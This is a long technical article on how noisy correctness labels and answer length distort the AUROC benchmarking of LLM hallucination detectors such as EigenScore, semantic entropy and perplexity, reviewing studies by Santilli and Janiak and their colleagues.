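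Longer sampled answers are less likely to match word for word. Suppose that two samples agree on each next token with probability 0.95, as long as they have agreed so far. They are then identical with probability 0.90 after 2 tokens, but only 0.36 after 20. Long answers would therefore produce more distinct wordings, fewer eigenvalues at 0.001 and a higher EigenScore, even if they all said the same thing. One could test this by sampling long answers that agree in meaning, or by removing duplicates before computing the score.

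A model may also write longer answers when it is unsure, in which case length and EigenScore would rise together because both reflect its uncertainty. The last token's hidden state may also vary more after a long sentence than after a single name, which would raise EigenScore for longer answers.

The choice of embedding could also change the effect of length. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, by default from the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that the last token's hidden state in a middle layer worked better. An average over many tokens tends to vary less than a single token's state, so the embeddings of long answers could lie closer together in this version. A correlation with length measured on one version of EigenScore may be weaker on the other, or even have the opposite sign.

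## Apple's 2025 study of errors shared by detector and label

A detector whose scores track answer length benefits from faulty labels only if the labeling errors also track length. Santilli and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, expressed this mathematically in 2025 and tested it on eight detectors and 450 answers that people had graded.

The work began when Santilli, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, examined two earlier papers that had reached conflicting conclusions, one using word-overlap labels and the other an LLM judge. They traced the conflict to answer length, which affected both the overlap labels and some of the detectors.

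### Errors unrelated to the score

The calculation starts from a, the probability that an answer marked right is right, and b, the probability that an answer marked wrong is wrong. Santilli and colleagues call these "TPR" and "TNR", which can mislead, because the true positive rate normally means the share of right answers that are marked right. Statisticians call a the positive predictive value, or precision, and b the negative predictive value.

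Suppose the label errors are independent of the detector's score, given the truth. Then mislabeled right answers have the same distribution of scores as correctly labeled right answers, and the same holds for wrong answers. Measured AUROC compares a random answer marked right with a random answer marked wrong. Either answer may be mislabeled, so the pair has four possible true states. In the table, a is 0.9, b is 0.8, and A is the true AUROC.

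| The answer marked right is | The answer marked wrong is | Probability | Chance that the second has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | A |
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 − A |

For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, the sum is 0.576 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.71. For one with 0.70, it is 0.64. In general, measured AUROC is

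A × ab + (1 − A) × (1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.5 × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5).

Independent errors pull every detector's expected AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, here 0.7. The better detector therefore still ranks higher in expectation as long as a + b is greater than 1, which holds for any labelling rule that does better than chance. The paper's main text calls measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, but its appendix says that the errors bias it towards 0.5, as the formula shows.

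The gap between the two detectors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, while the random variation from a limited number of questions stays about the same. An experimenter would therefore need roughly twice as many questions to tell the detectors apart with the same confidence.

The theory of training classifiers on noisy labels offers a precedent. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) showed that one can optimize AUROC without knowing the error rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits work from 2015 with showing that training for AUROC on noisy labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones.

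### Whether the classes must be balanced

Ielanskyi and colleagues derived a similar formula at about the same time. They flip each label with the same probability p, whatever the answer, and obtain

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p.

This is the formula above with a and b both equal to 1 − p. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

The derivation relies on what the paper calls a "class balance assumption", and a simple count shows that the formula needs it. In one of the paper's tests, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 94% of SQuAD questions correctly. In a set of 100 answers, random flips with p = 0.1 would, on average, mark 9.4 of the 94 right answers as wrong and leave 5.4 of the 6 wrong answers marked wrong. Most of the answers marked wrong would then be right, so b is 5.4/14.8, or 0.36. Since a is 0.99, the factor a + b − 1 is 0.36, and a true AUROC of 0.80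 would be measured as 0.61 instead of 0.74.

The formula works for any mix of right and wrong answers if p instead means the share of faulty marks within each marked group. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes an established framework that defines label errors this way and does not restrict how common each mark is. The a and b of Santilli and colleagues fit this framework, so their formula does not require equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But even when a labelling rule has fixed error rates, its a and b differ between easy and hard datasets.

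On a single set of answers, independent errors don't change the ranking of detectors, with or without balance, because they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. They can change a ranking based on averages over several datasets, which is the kind that most benchmarks report, because the factor can differ between datasets. Suppose one detector has true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60 on two datasets, and another has 0.68 and 0.74. The second has the higher average, 0.71 to 0.70. If the factors are 0.9 on the first dataset and 0.4 on the second, the measured averages are 0.655 for the first detector and 0.629 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

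### Errors that follow length

The result is different when the label errors depend on length. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are right. The labels of the short answers are correct, but the labelling rule marks every long answer wrong, as ROUGE-L with the usual thresholds does when references have one word. A length baseline gives long answers a score of 1 and short answers 0. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to be long.

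Only the short correct answers are now labeled correct. The answers labeled wrong are an equal mix of short wrong, long correct and long wrong answers. A short wrong answer gets the same score as a short correct one, which counts as half, and a long answer always scores higher. The measured AUROC is therefore (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.83.

The same labels give very different results for other detectors. The table lists the scores that five imaginary detectors give to each kind of answer.

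| Detector | Short right | Long right | Short wrong | Long wrong | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Shortness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Perfect, ignores length | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Perfect, rises with length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect, falls with length | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

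In this example, a perfect detector that ignores length gets the same result as length alone. A perfect detector whose scores fall with length does worse than length alone, even though it never gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. Testing more questions would not correct this, because nothing in the example comes from chance.

The effect is smaller when the rule marks only some of the long correct answers as wrong. If it marks half of them as wrong and makes no other errors, the length baseline's measured score is 0.63.

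Labeling errors improve a detector's test result if it tends to give high scores to right answers mislabeled as wrong, or low scores to wrong answers mislabeled as right. They worsen the result if its scores tend the other way. Overlap labels therefore favor detectors whose scores rise with answer length and penalize those whose scores fall with it.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied errors whose probability varies from item to item. They require that, for every item, the chance of a false mark if the true label is positive and the chance if it is negative add up to less than 1. For the long answers in the example, the two chances are 1 and 0, which add up to exactly 1, so the mark on a long answer gives no information about whether the answer is right. They also prove that training for AUROC still works for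 one class of these errors, roughly those that are most common where the true label is most uncertain. Errors caused by length don't fit that pattern, because a long answer can be plainly right and still be marked wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for this case, but it misses most of the effect. It splits the pairs into those with zero, one or two false marks, and assigns 0.5 to pairs with one false mark "by symmetry". In the example, each of those pairs contains a short right answer and a long right answer falsely marked wrong, and length orders all of them the same way. With the shares of false marks taken within each marked group, the formula gives 0.67 for the length baseline instead of 0.83. A simulation in the paper supports the formula, but it uses synthetic random data, in which errors and scores need not share a cause such as length.

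Length is only one factor that could cause errors in both the detector and the label. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words in an answer might raise a detector's score and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. When a model states its own confidence in words and another model judges the answer, writing style might affect both the stated confidence and the judgment.

The study's abstract claims a proof that any such shared bias skews the ranking of detectors. The derivation shows which way a detector's AUROC moves but not how far, and a bias that moved every detector's AUROC equally would not change their ranking. The appendix makes the weaker claim that the ranking may change. Experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

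### The 450 answers marked by people

To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues took 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered each in "a single brief but complete sentence". Four annotators per answer judged whether it meant the same as the reference. They were told to ignore their own knowledge and to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction, so a full sentence could count as correct even if the reference was one word.

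The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators each mark half of the answers as right, they would agree on half by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. A rule that marks every answer as wrong has a kappa of 0, even if most answers are wrong.

The table gives the range of kappa over the four sets of human marks. "SQuAD F1" is a word-overlap measure that ignores word order.

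| Labelling rule | All 450 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.38–0.48 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.06–0.11 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.11–0.15 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.24–0.30 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.00–0.02 |
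| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.04–0.13 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.65–0.79 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.90 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Other human annotators | 0.83–0.86 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.60–0.85 |

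Overall, AlignScore and the LLM judge agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. ROUGE-L recall came next. The F1 form of ROUGE-L did far worse at every threshold in the table. The similarity measures also did far worse, even though Santilli and colleagues had chosen the BERTScore threshold to maximize agreement with the annotators.

The two rules with no overall agreement, ROUGE-L at 0.5 and SentenceBERT at 0.9, are the ones Chen and colleagues had used for EigenScore, with the same similarity model. Their labels may still have been useful, because a labelling rule that fails completely for one prompt can work for another, and the worked cases in their paper are mostly answers of a few words, not full sentences.

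No single ROUGE-L threshold suited all the datasets. On TriviaQA, 0.1 worked much better than 0.3, but on SimpleQA the reverse was true. SimpleQA's references may be longer on average, so a wrong answer could pass at 0.1 by sharing a word with the reference. The SimpleQA figures are also the least certain. A model of this size probably gets few of these questions right, so a few answers can change kappa a lot, which would explain why the annotators agreed less on this dataset.

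Santilli and colleagues also plotted the score behind each label against answer length for 150 answers on which all four annotators agreed. ROUGE-L scores were higher for shorter answers, so no fixed threshold separated right from wrong answers well. AlignScore separated them at all lengths. Using only unanimous cases makes the plot easier to read but leaves out disputed answers. Some of these may be long answers with doubtful extra detail, where a judge would be most likely to make length-related errors.

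The remaining errors may do harm even when agreement is high. If half of the answers are right, a kappa of 0.83 means disagreement on about 8% of all answers, or about 38 of 450. That is too few to test precisely whether the judge's errors depend on length.

### The effect on the ranking

The main benchmark combined eight detectors, seven types of label, four datasets and four models. The datasets were the three from the human study plus SQuAD, where the model also saw the passage. The models were Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and the detector scores fixed and changed only the labels. They also added two length baselines, one that counted tokens and one that counted characters.

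Four of the detectors were perplexity, two versions of semantic entropy and a probe trained on labels from the LLM judge. The fifth was a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels. The other three work as follows:

- Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens and reverses the sign, without perplexity's correction for length.
- Mean token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer.
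- Naive entropy is computed from the probabilities of several sampled answers, without grouping those that mean the same.

The ranking changed with the labels. The length baselines were competitive with the real detectors under most overlap and similarity labels, but came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. The order of the detectors was fairly stable across the three kinds of label that agreed best with human judgments: ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the LLM judge.

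Correlations between the scores, the labels and answer length explain why. The first column of the table gives the correlation between a detector's score and answer length. The other two show how strongly low scores correlate with the label "right". The published chart appears to treat scores as confidence, so the first column reverses the chart's signs. On one set of answers, the correlations with the label "right" rank detectors in the same order as AUROC does.

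| Detector | Score and length | Low score and "right" from ROUGE-L at 0.3 | Low score and "right" from the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
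| Mean token entropy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalized | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With ROUGE-L labels, the detectors rank almost in order of their correlation with answer length, and length itself ranks first. With the judge's labels, length has no value as a detector, and sequence probability has almost none. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this length bias explains why sequence probability ranked high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues that used overlap and similarity labels.

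Perplexity is a real case of deflation. Its scores tend to fall as answers get longer, so ROUGE-L labels make it look worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.2. With the judge's labels, its correlation is 0.2, higher than sequence probability's. ROUGE-L labels also deflate mean token entropy's results, though less strongly.

Normalization did not reliably remove the effect of length. Length-normalized semantic entropy correlated more strongly with length (0.3) than the unnormalized version did (−0.1). It was also the better detector under the judge's labels, so a detector that correlates moderately with length may still measure more than length.

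### What the probes add

The two probes were the only internal-state detectors in the benchmark. Both are logistic regressions on the hidden state of the answer's last token, and they differ only in their training labels. The probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of 0.7 with answer length, and the one trained on judge labels had a correlation of 0.0. The hidden state evidently contains information about both length and correctness, and the labels determine which of these a probe learns.

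The first probe's labels came from ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5 according to the paper's charts, but from recall with a threshold of 0.5 according to its appendix. The strong correlation with length suggests that F1 was used, because recall does not depend on the length of the answer.

Each probe also did best when the test labels came from the same rule as its training labels, or a similar one. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model is used in both the detector and the labelling, shared errors could inflate the result, although they expect the effect to be small because such errors are rare. The second probe is close to this situation, since it was trained on labels from the same Qwen2.5-72B judge that labelled the test answers. Its correlation with correctness falls from 0.4 under the judge's labels to 0.3 under both AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall. It still outperforms all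 the other detectors under those two rules, so most of its advantage does not depend on the judge's errors.

### How far the results reach

All the tests used question answering with short references, and all four models had about 7 billion parameters. Santilli and colleagues expect similar problems in tasks such as summarization, where overlap measures also depend on length, but did not test any. They recommend checking a judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. Their own check covered only answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the same family as the judge, so it doesn't show how well the judge marks answers from Falcon or Mistral.

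The finding that answer length does not help predict errors when a judge labels correctness is also limited to this setting, in which every model was told to write one brief sentence. Other experiments have found that length does help, and a later paper, *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, recommends the length of a model's reasoning as a practical measure of confidence.

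The benchmark included neither a log-determinant score nor effective rank, so it cannot show how much of their reported performance came from faulty labels. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore and effective rank rise strongly with answer length. If the argument is right, overlap labels should inflate the AUROC of both, and switching to a judge's labels should lower it by more than independent errors could explain. The single-pass log-determinant score correlated only weakly with length, so this bias should affect it much less.

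## Six detectors relabelled by an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* tests this prediction about EigenScore and effective rank. Janiak and colleagues computed each detector's scores once and compared them with two sets of labels for the same answers.

### How the experiment ran

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 4,150 from SQuAD and 3,842 from TriviaQA. The SQuAD questions came without their Wikipedia passages, so the models had to answer every question from memory. The zero-shot prompts contained only the question and an instruction to answer "as briefly as possible". The few-shot prompts added five sample questions with answers of one or two words, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah".

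For each question, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at 1.0 for the detectors that compare several answers. The first answer received two labels, one from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with refusals counted as hallucinations. The judge's prompt included four graded examples. In one of them, the reference is just "Robert Downey Jr." and a full sentence about his role as Iron Man is graded "correct", which showed the judge that extra detail was acceptable.

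The six detectors are perplexity, semantic entropy, EigenScore, effective rank, the single-pass log-determinant score and length-normalized entropy, which averages the negative log-probability per token over the sampled answers.

### Scores under both sets of labels

The table gives zero-shot AUROC, with the label from ROUGE-L first and the label from the judge second.

| Model | Detector | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
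|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 / 0.700 | 0.703 / 0.687 | 0.733 / 0.789 | 0.715 / 0.725 |
| Llama | Length-normalized entropy | 0.521 / 0.605 | 0.558 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 0.636 | 0.547 / 0.617 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.778 / 0.742 | 0.707 / 0.705 | 0.769 / 0.832 | 0.751 / 0.760 |
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.816 / 0.686 | 0.720 / 0.638 | 0.752 / 0.734 | 0.763 / 0.686 |
| Llama | Effective rank | 0.825 / 0.632 | 0.754 / 0.621 | 0.717 / 0.660 | 0.765 / 0.638 |
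| Llama | Log-determinant | 0.511 / 0.515 | 0.521 / 0.536 | 0.604 / 0.509 | 0.545 / 0.520 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 / 0.584 | 0.516 / 0.500 | 0.843 / 0.627 | 0.737 / 0.570 |
| Mistral | Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 / 0.645 | 0.734 / 0.657 | 0.586 / 0.596 | 0.679 / 0.633 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.836 / 0.729 | 0.784 / 0.701 | 0.726 / 0.707 | 0.782 / 0.712 |
| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.873 / 0.669 | 0.803 / 0.648 | 0.775 / 0.652 | 0.817 / 0.656 |
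| Mistral | Effective rank | 0.925 / 0.678 | 0.518 / 0.511 | 0.851 / 0.645 | 0.765 / 0.611 |
| Mistral | Log-determinant | 0.628 / 0.508 | 0.562 / 0.518 | 0.843 / 0.606 | 0.678 / 0.544 |

AUROC is lower with the judge's labels in 28 of the 36 comparisons. Most of the drop is in Mistral's results, where the average over all detectors and datasets falls from 0.74 to 0.62, while Llama's falls from 0.68 to 0.66. The results come from a single run, but with thousands of questions the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.01 to 0.02, so noise does not explain the large drops.

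EigenScore and effective rank score lower with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L labels in all six of their comparisons, as expected from the shared length bias. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, EigenScore falls from 0.873 to 0.669 and effective rank from 0.925 to 0.678. The ranking of the detectors also changes. With ROUGE-L labels, effective rank has the highest average on Llama and EigenScore has the highest on Mistral, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranks first on both. These drops are much larger than the gains in some newer papers, such as the lead of at most 0.006 over EigenScore that Wang and colleagues reported with ROUGE-L labels.

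Semantic entropy is steadier than the internal-state detectors, with a mean change of +0.009 on Llama and −0.070 on Mistral, though it loses 0.107 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Length-normalized entropy loses less on Mistral, 0.046 on average, but it was a weaker detector before the relabelling.

The log-determinant score correlates only weakly with answer length, yet on Mistral's TriviaQA answers it falls from 0.843 to 0.606, the largest loss of any detector on that set. On Llama's answers to NQ-Open and SQuAD it barely changes. A correlation measured over a whole model can evidently hide a strong dependence on length within one dataset. Under the judge's labels, the score averages 0.520 on Llama and 0.544 on Mistral, close to chance. Raimondi and colleagues also found it only slightly better than chance on human-annotated passages, so the weak result isn't peculiar to this judge.

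### The right answers that ROUGE-L rejected

The models' measured accuracy differs widely between the two labelling rules. The last column of the next table gives the change in AUROC when the judge's labels replace those from ROUGE-L, averaged over the six detectors.

| Model and prompt | Dataset | Right by ROUGE-L | Right by judge | Refusals | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% | 139 | −0.05 |
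| Llama, zero-shot | SQuAD | 20.2% | 25.0% | 447 | −0.03 |
| Llama, zero-shot | TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% | 39 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% | 72 | −0.17 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | SQuAD | 5.8% | 25.3% | 116 | −0.06 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% | 2 | −0.13 |
| Llama, few-shot | NQ-Open | 28.1% | 29.2% | 692 | −0.04 |
| Llama, few-shot | SQuAD | 22.0% | 18.3% | 924 | +0.01 |
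| Llama, few-shot | TriviaQA | 63.7% | 69.4% | 95 | +0.03 |
| Mistral, few-shot | NQ-Open | 20.9% | 35.8% | 117 | −0.11 |
| Mistral, few-shot | SQuAD | 16.0% | 22.6% | 230 | −0.10 |
| Mistral, few-shot | TriviaQA | 53.8% | 69.7% | 11 | −0.04 |

Mistral's answers were often long despite the instruction to be brief. ROUGE-L marks only 282 of its zero-shot NQ-Open answers as right, while the judge accepts about 1,408. ROUGE-L therefore labels as hallucinations at least 1,126 answers that the judge considers right, a third of all the answers it labels that way. To do well on the ROUGE-L test, a detector mainly has to pick out the few answers short enough to match the reference. Among the zero-shot runs, the two with the widest gaps between ROUGE-L and judge accuracy also have the largest losses in AUROC.

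Labelling errors that are independent of the detectors' scores could not have produced the ROUGE-L results. Such errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so better labels should raise it. If the judge's labels are correct, at most 66% of the answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong on this set are actually wrong. With independent errors, even a perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of at most 0.83. Semantic entropy, perplexity, EigenScore and effective rank all score above 0.83 with the ROUGE-L labels.

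The same formula takes each detector's result under the judge and gives the highest result it could get under ROUGE-L if errors were independent. The table compares this limit with the measured result for two zero-shot sets.

| Detector | Llama, TriviaQA: limit | Llama, TriviaQA: measured | Mistral, NQ-Open: limit | Mistral, NQ-Open: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.852 |
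| Length-normalized entropy | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.596 | 0.718 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.733 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.836 |
| EigenScore | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.873 |
| Effective rank | 0.612 | 0.717 | 0.618 | 0.925 |
| Log-determinant | 0.506 | 0.604 | 0.505 | 0.628 |

On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the three detectors that use token probabilities or meanings come within 0.04 of the limit. Most of the labeling errors act like random noise for these detectors, which explains why their scores rise when the judge relabels the answers. The three internal-state detectors exceed the limit by about 0.1 on the same answers. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, all six detectors exceed it, and effective rank does so by 0.31.

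### Signs that the detectors' direction was not fixed

Many of the AUROC values in *The Illusion of Progress* are close to 0.5, but none is below it under either prompt. If a high score always counted as a sign of a hallucination, some of the weak detectors should have had AUROCs slightly below 0.5. The most likely explanation is that Janiak and colleagues reversed a detector's scores whenever this raised its AUROC.

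Perplexity on Mistral supports this reading. It tends to fall as answers get longer, so under ROUGE-L labels it should do worse than chance, as it did in the Apple study, but the published value on NQ-Open is 0.852. That would make sense if the original value was 0.148 and was subtracted from 1, meaning that high perplexity went with answers marked right. The paper's most dramatic loss would then come from treating low perplexity as a sign of hallucination, which nobody would do in practice. Effective rank raises a similar doubt. The paper suggests that a low rank signals a hallucination, but effective rank rises with length, so its 0.925 probably comes from treating a high rank as the signal.

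The log-determinant score's averages of 0.520 and 0.544 are a best case if its direction was reversed on the datasets where that raised the result. Using the same direction on all three datasets would give equal or lower averages.

The ROUGE-L entry for perplexity with Mistral on SQuAD also looks like a mistake. It is 0.516, compared with 0.852 on NQ-Open and 0.843 on TriviaQA. The paper's repetition test starts from the same values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA, but from 0.842 for SQuAD. If 0.842 is correct, perplexity's average with Mistral under ROUGE-L is 0.85, not 0.74.

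Janiak and colleagues report even larger discrepancies with a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, but these are poor evidence. A random detector's expected score on this measure equals the share of answers marked as hallucinations. On Mistral's zero-shot NQ-Open answers, that share is 92.2% under ROUGE-L and 61.0% under the judge, so relabelling alone would lower a random detector's expected score by 0.31. Some of the values also can't be right as published. With 92.2% of answers marked as hallucinations, even the worst possible ranking of the answers would score about 0.78, but the paper reports 0.664 for perplexity and 0.658 for effective rank.

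### The 45.9% figure

*The Illusion of Progress* states in its abstract that established detectors lose up to 45.9% when an LLM judge supplies the labels. This figure comes from one result, perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC falls by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's percentage is the drop divided by the lower score. A percentage drop is normally calculated from the starting value, which gives 31.5%.

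The paper uses both conventions. In its main results, it reports that effective rank on Llama loses 20.2% on average. In its comparison of prompts, it reports the same fall, from 0.765 to 0.638, as 16.7%, because there it divides by the ROUGE-L score.

Both percentages are hard to interpret because a useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. The last column below shows how much of the detector's margin above 0.5 disappears. All results are zero-shot.

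| Detector | Model and dataset | Loss in AUROC | Loss as published | Loss relative to ROUGE-L score | Share of lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.268 | 45.9% | 31.5% | 76% |
| Effective rank | Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.247 | 36.4% | 26.7% | 58% |
| Log-determinant | Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.237 | 39.2% | 28.1% | 69% |
| EigenScore | Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.204 | 30.4% | 23.4% | 55% |
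| EigenScore | Llama, NQ-Open | 0.130 | 19.0% | 15.9% | 41% |

The headline percentage is too high by the usual convention, but the losses are larger than it implies when measured against chance. The figures for EigenScore and effective rank are more informative about the internal-state detectors than the figure for perplexity, because perplexity's direction is in doubt.

### What sample answers in the prompt change

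Adding five sample answers to the prompt makes the two sets of labels agree more closely. Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 29.0% to 53.8% when ROUGE-L labels the answers, but only from 64.8% to 69.7% when the LLM judge does. Mistral learned the format of the reference answers from the samples and probably little else, as Janiak and colleagues also suspect.

The table gives mean AUROC over the three datasets with the few-shot prompt.

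| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.830 | 0.697 |
| Log-determinant | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.641 |

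On Llama, no detector's average now differs by more than about 0.03 between the two sets of labels. On Mistral, effective rank still loses 0.133 and perplexity 0.142. EigenScore loses 0.066, down from 0.161 in the zero-shot runs, but length-normalized entropy loses 0.095, twice as much as in those runs.

The few-shot prompt also improves several detectors under the judge's own labels. Among the internal-state detectors, the log-determinant score gains the most on average, rising from 0.520 to 0.648 on Llama and from 0.544 to 0.641 on Mistral. Its near-chance results are therefore limited to the zero-shot prompt. But the gain isn't clear evidence that the score measures truth, because answer length alone did better than it with the few-shot prompt too.

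Refusals complicate the comparison for Llama. With sample answers in the prompt, it refused far more questions from NQ-Open and SQuAD, and refusals make up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong on each dataset. A refusal written as a sentence looks very different from a one-word answer, so a detector can score higher by recognizing refusals, even though they contain no false claim. Refusals can't fully explain the higher scores, since the log-determinant score also rises from 0.509 to 0.618 on TriviaQA, where Llama refused only 95 questions.

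Refusals also explain why the accuracy table shows Llama doing worse on NQ-Open when it sees sample answers. By the judge's labels, its accuracy falls from 43.2% to 29.2%. The extra refusals amount to 15% of the questions, enough to account for the whole drop.

### The 200 answers that people marked

All of these comparisons depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels being better than ROUGE-L's. Janiak and colleagues tested this on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Three unpaid annotators, recruited from friends and acquaintances in Poland, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals again counted as wrong. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) state that they did not print the annotators' instructions and followed another paper's guidelines.

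The published precision and recall are 0.401 and 0.957 for ROUGE-L, and 0.736 and 0.957 for the judge. Both measures depend on which class counts as positive, and the text is inconsistent about this. The abstract says ROUGE has extremely low precision, but a later passage refers to its "high precision" and says it misses many critical errors. The August 2025 preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* makes the second claim twice.

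The numbers settle the matter. The following counts reproduce every published figure if "wrong" is the positive class.

| Label | Wrong according to people (70) | Right according to people (130) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L: wrong | 67 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L: right | 3 | 30 |
| Judge: wrong | 67 | 24 |
| Judge: right | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE-L catches 67 of the 70 wrong answers, a recall of 0.957, but it also rejects 100 of the 130 right ones, so its precision is only 67/167, or 0.401. These figures treat "wrong" as the positive class. If "right" were the positive class, a recall of 0.957 would mean that ROUGE-L accepted nearly every right answer, which contradicts the accuracy table. The abstract is therefore correct, and the passages about high precision are mistaken.

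The counts also show that the figures in the paper's "Agreement" column, 0.142 and 0.723, are kappa values. The ROUGE-L label matched the human mark on 48.5% of answers, and the judge's label matched it on 86.5%.

Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. The counts imply between 76 and 130 disagreements among the 200 answers, although an appendix seems to say that all 200 were disagreements. If they were, exactly one of the two labels would match the human mark on each answer, and the shares of ROUGE-L and judge labels that match would add up to 100% rather than 135%.

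If exactly half of the 200 answers were disagreements, the counts imply that ROUGE-L matched people on 12 of those 100 and on 85 of the other 100. If disagreements made up a third of the sample, close to the minimum rate for Mistral's zero-shot NQ-Open answers, ROUGE-L would match people about 61% of the time and the judge would stay at 86%, a smaller but still clear lead. The paper's comparison with the judge's labels also suggests that ROUGE-L does better on the full set of answers than in the human study. Its precision averages 0.629 over all of Mistral's zero-shot answers, compared with 0.401 in the human study.

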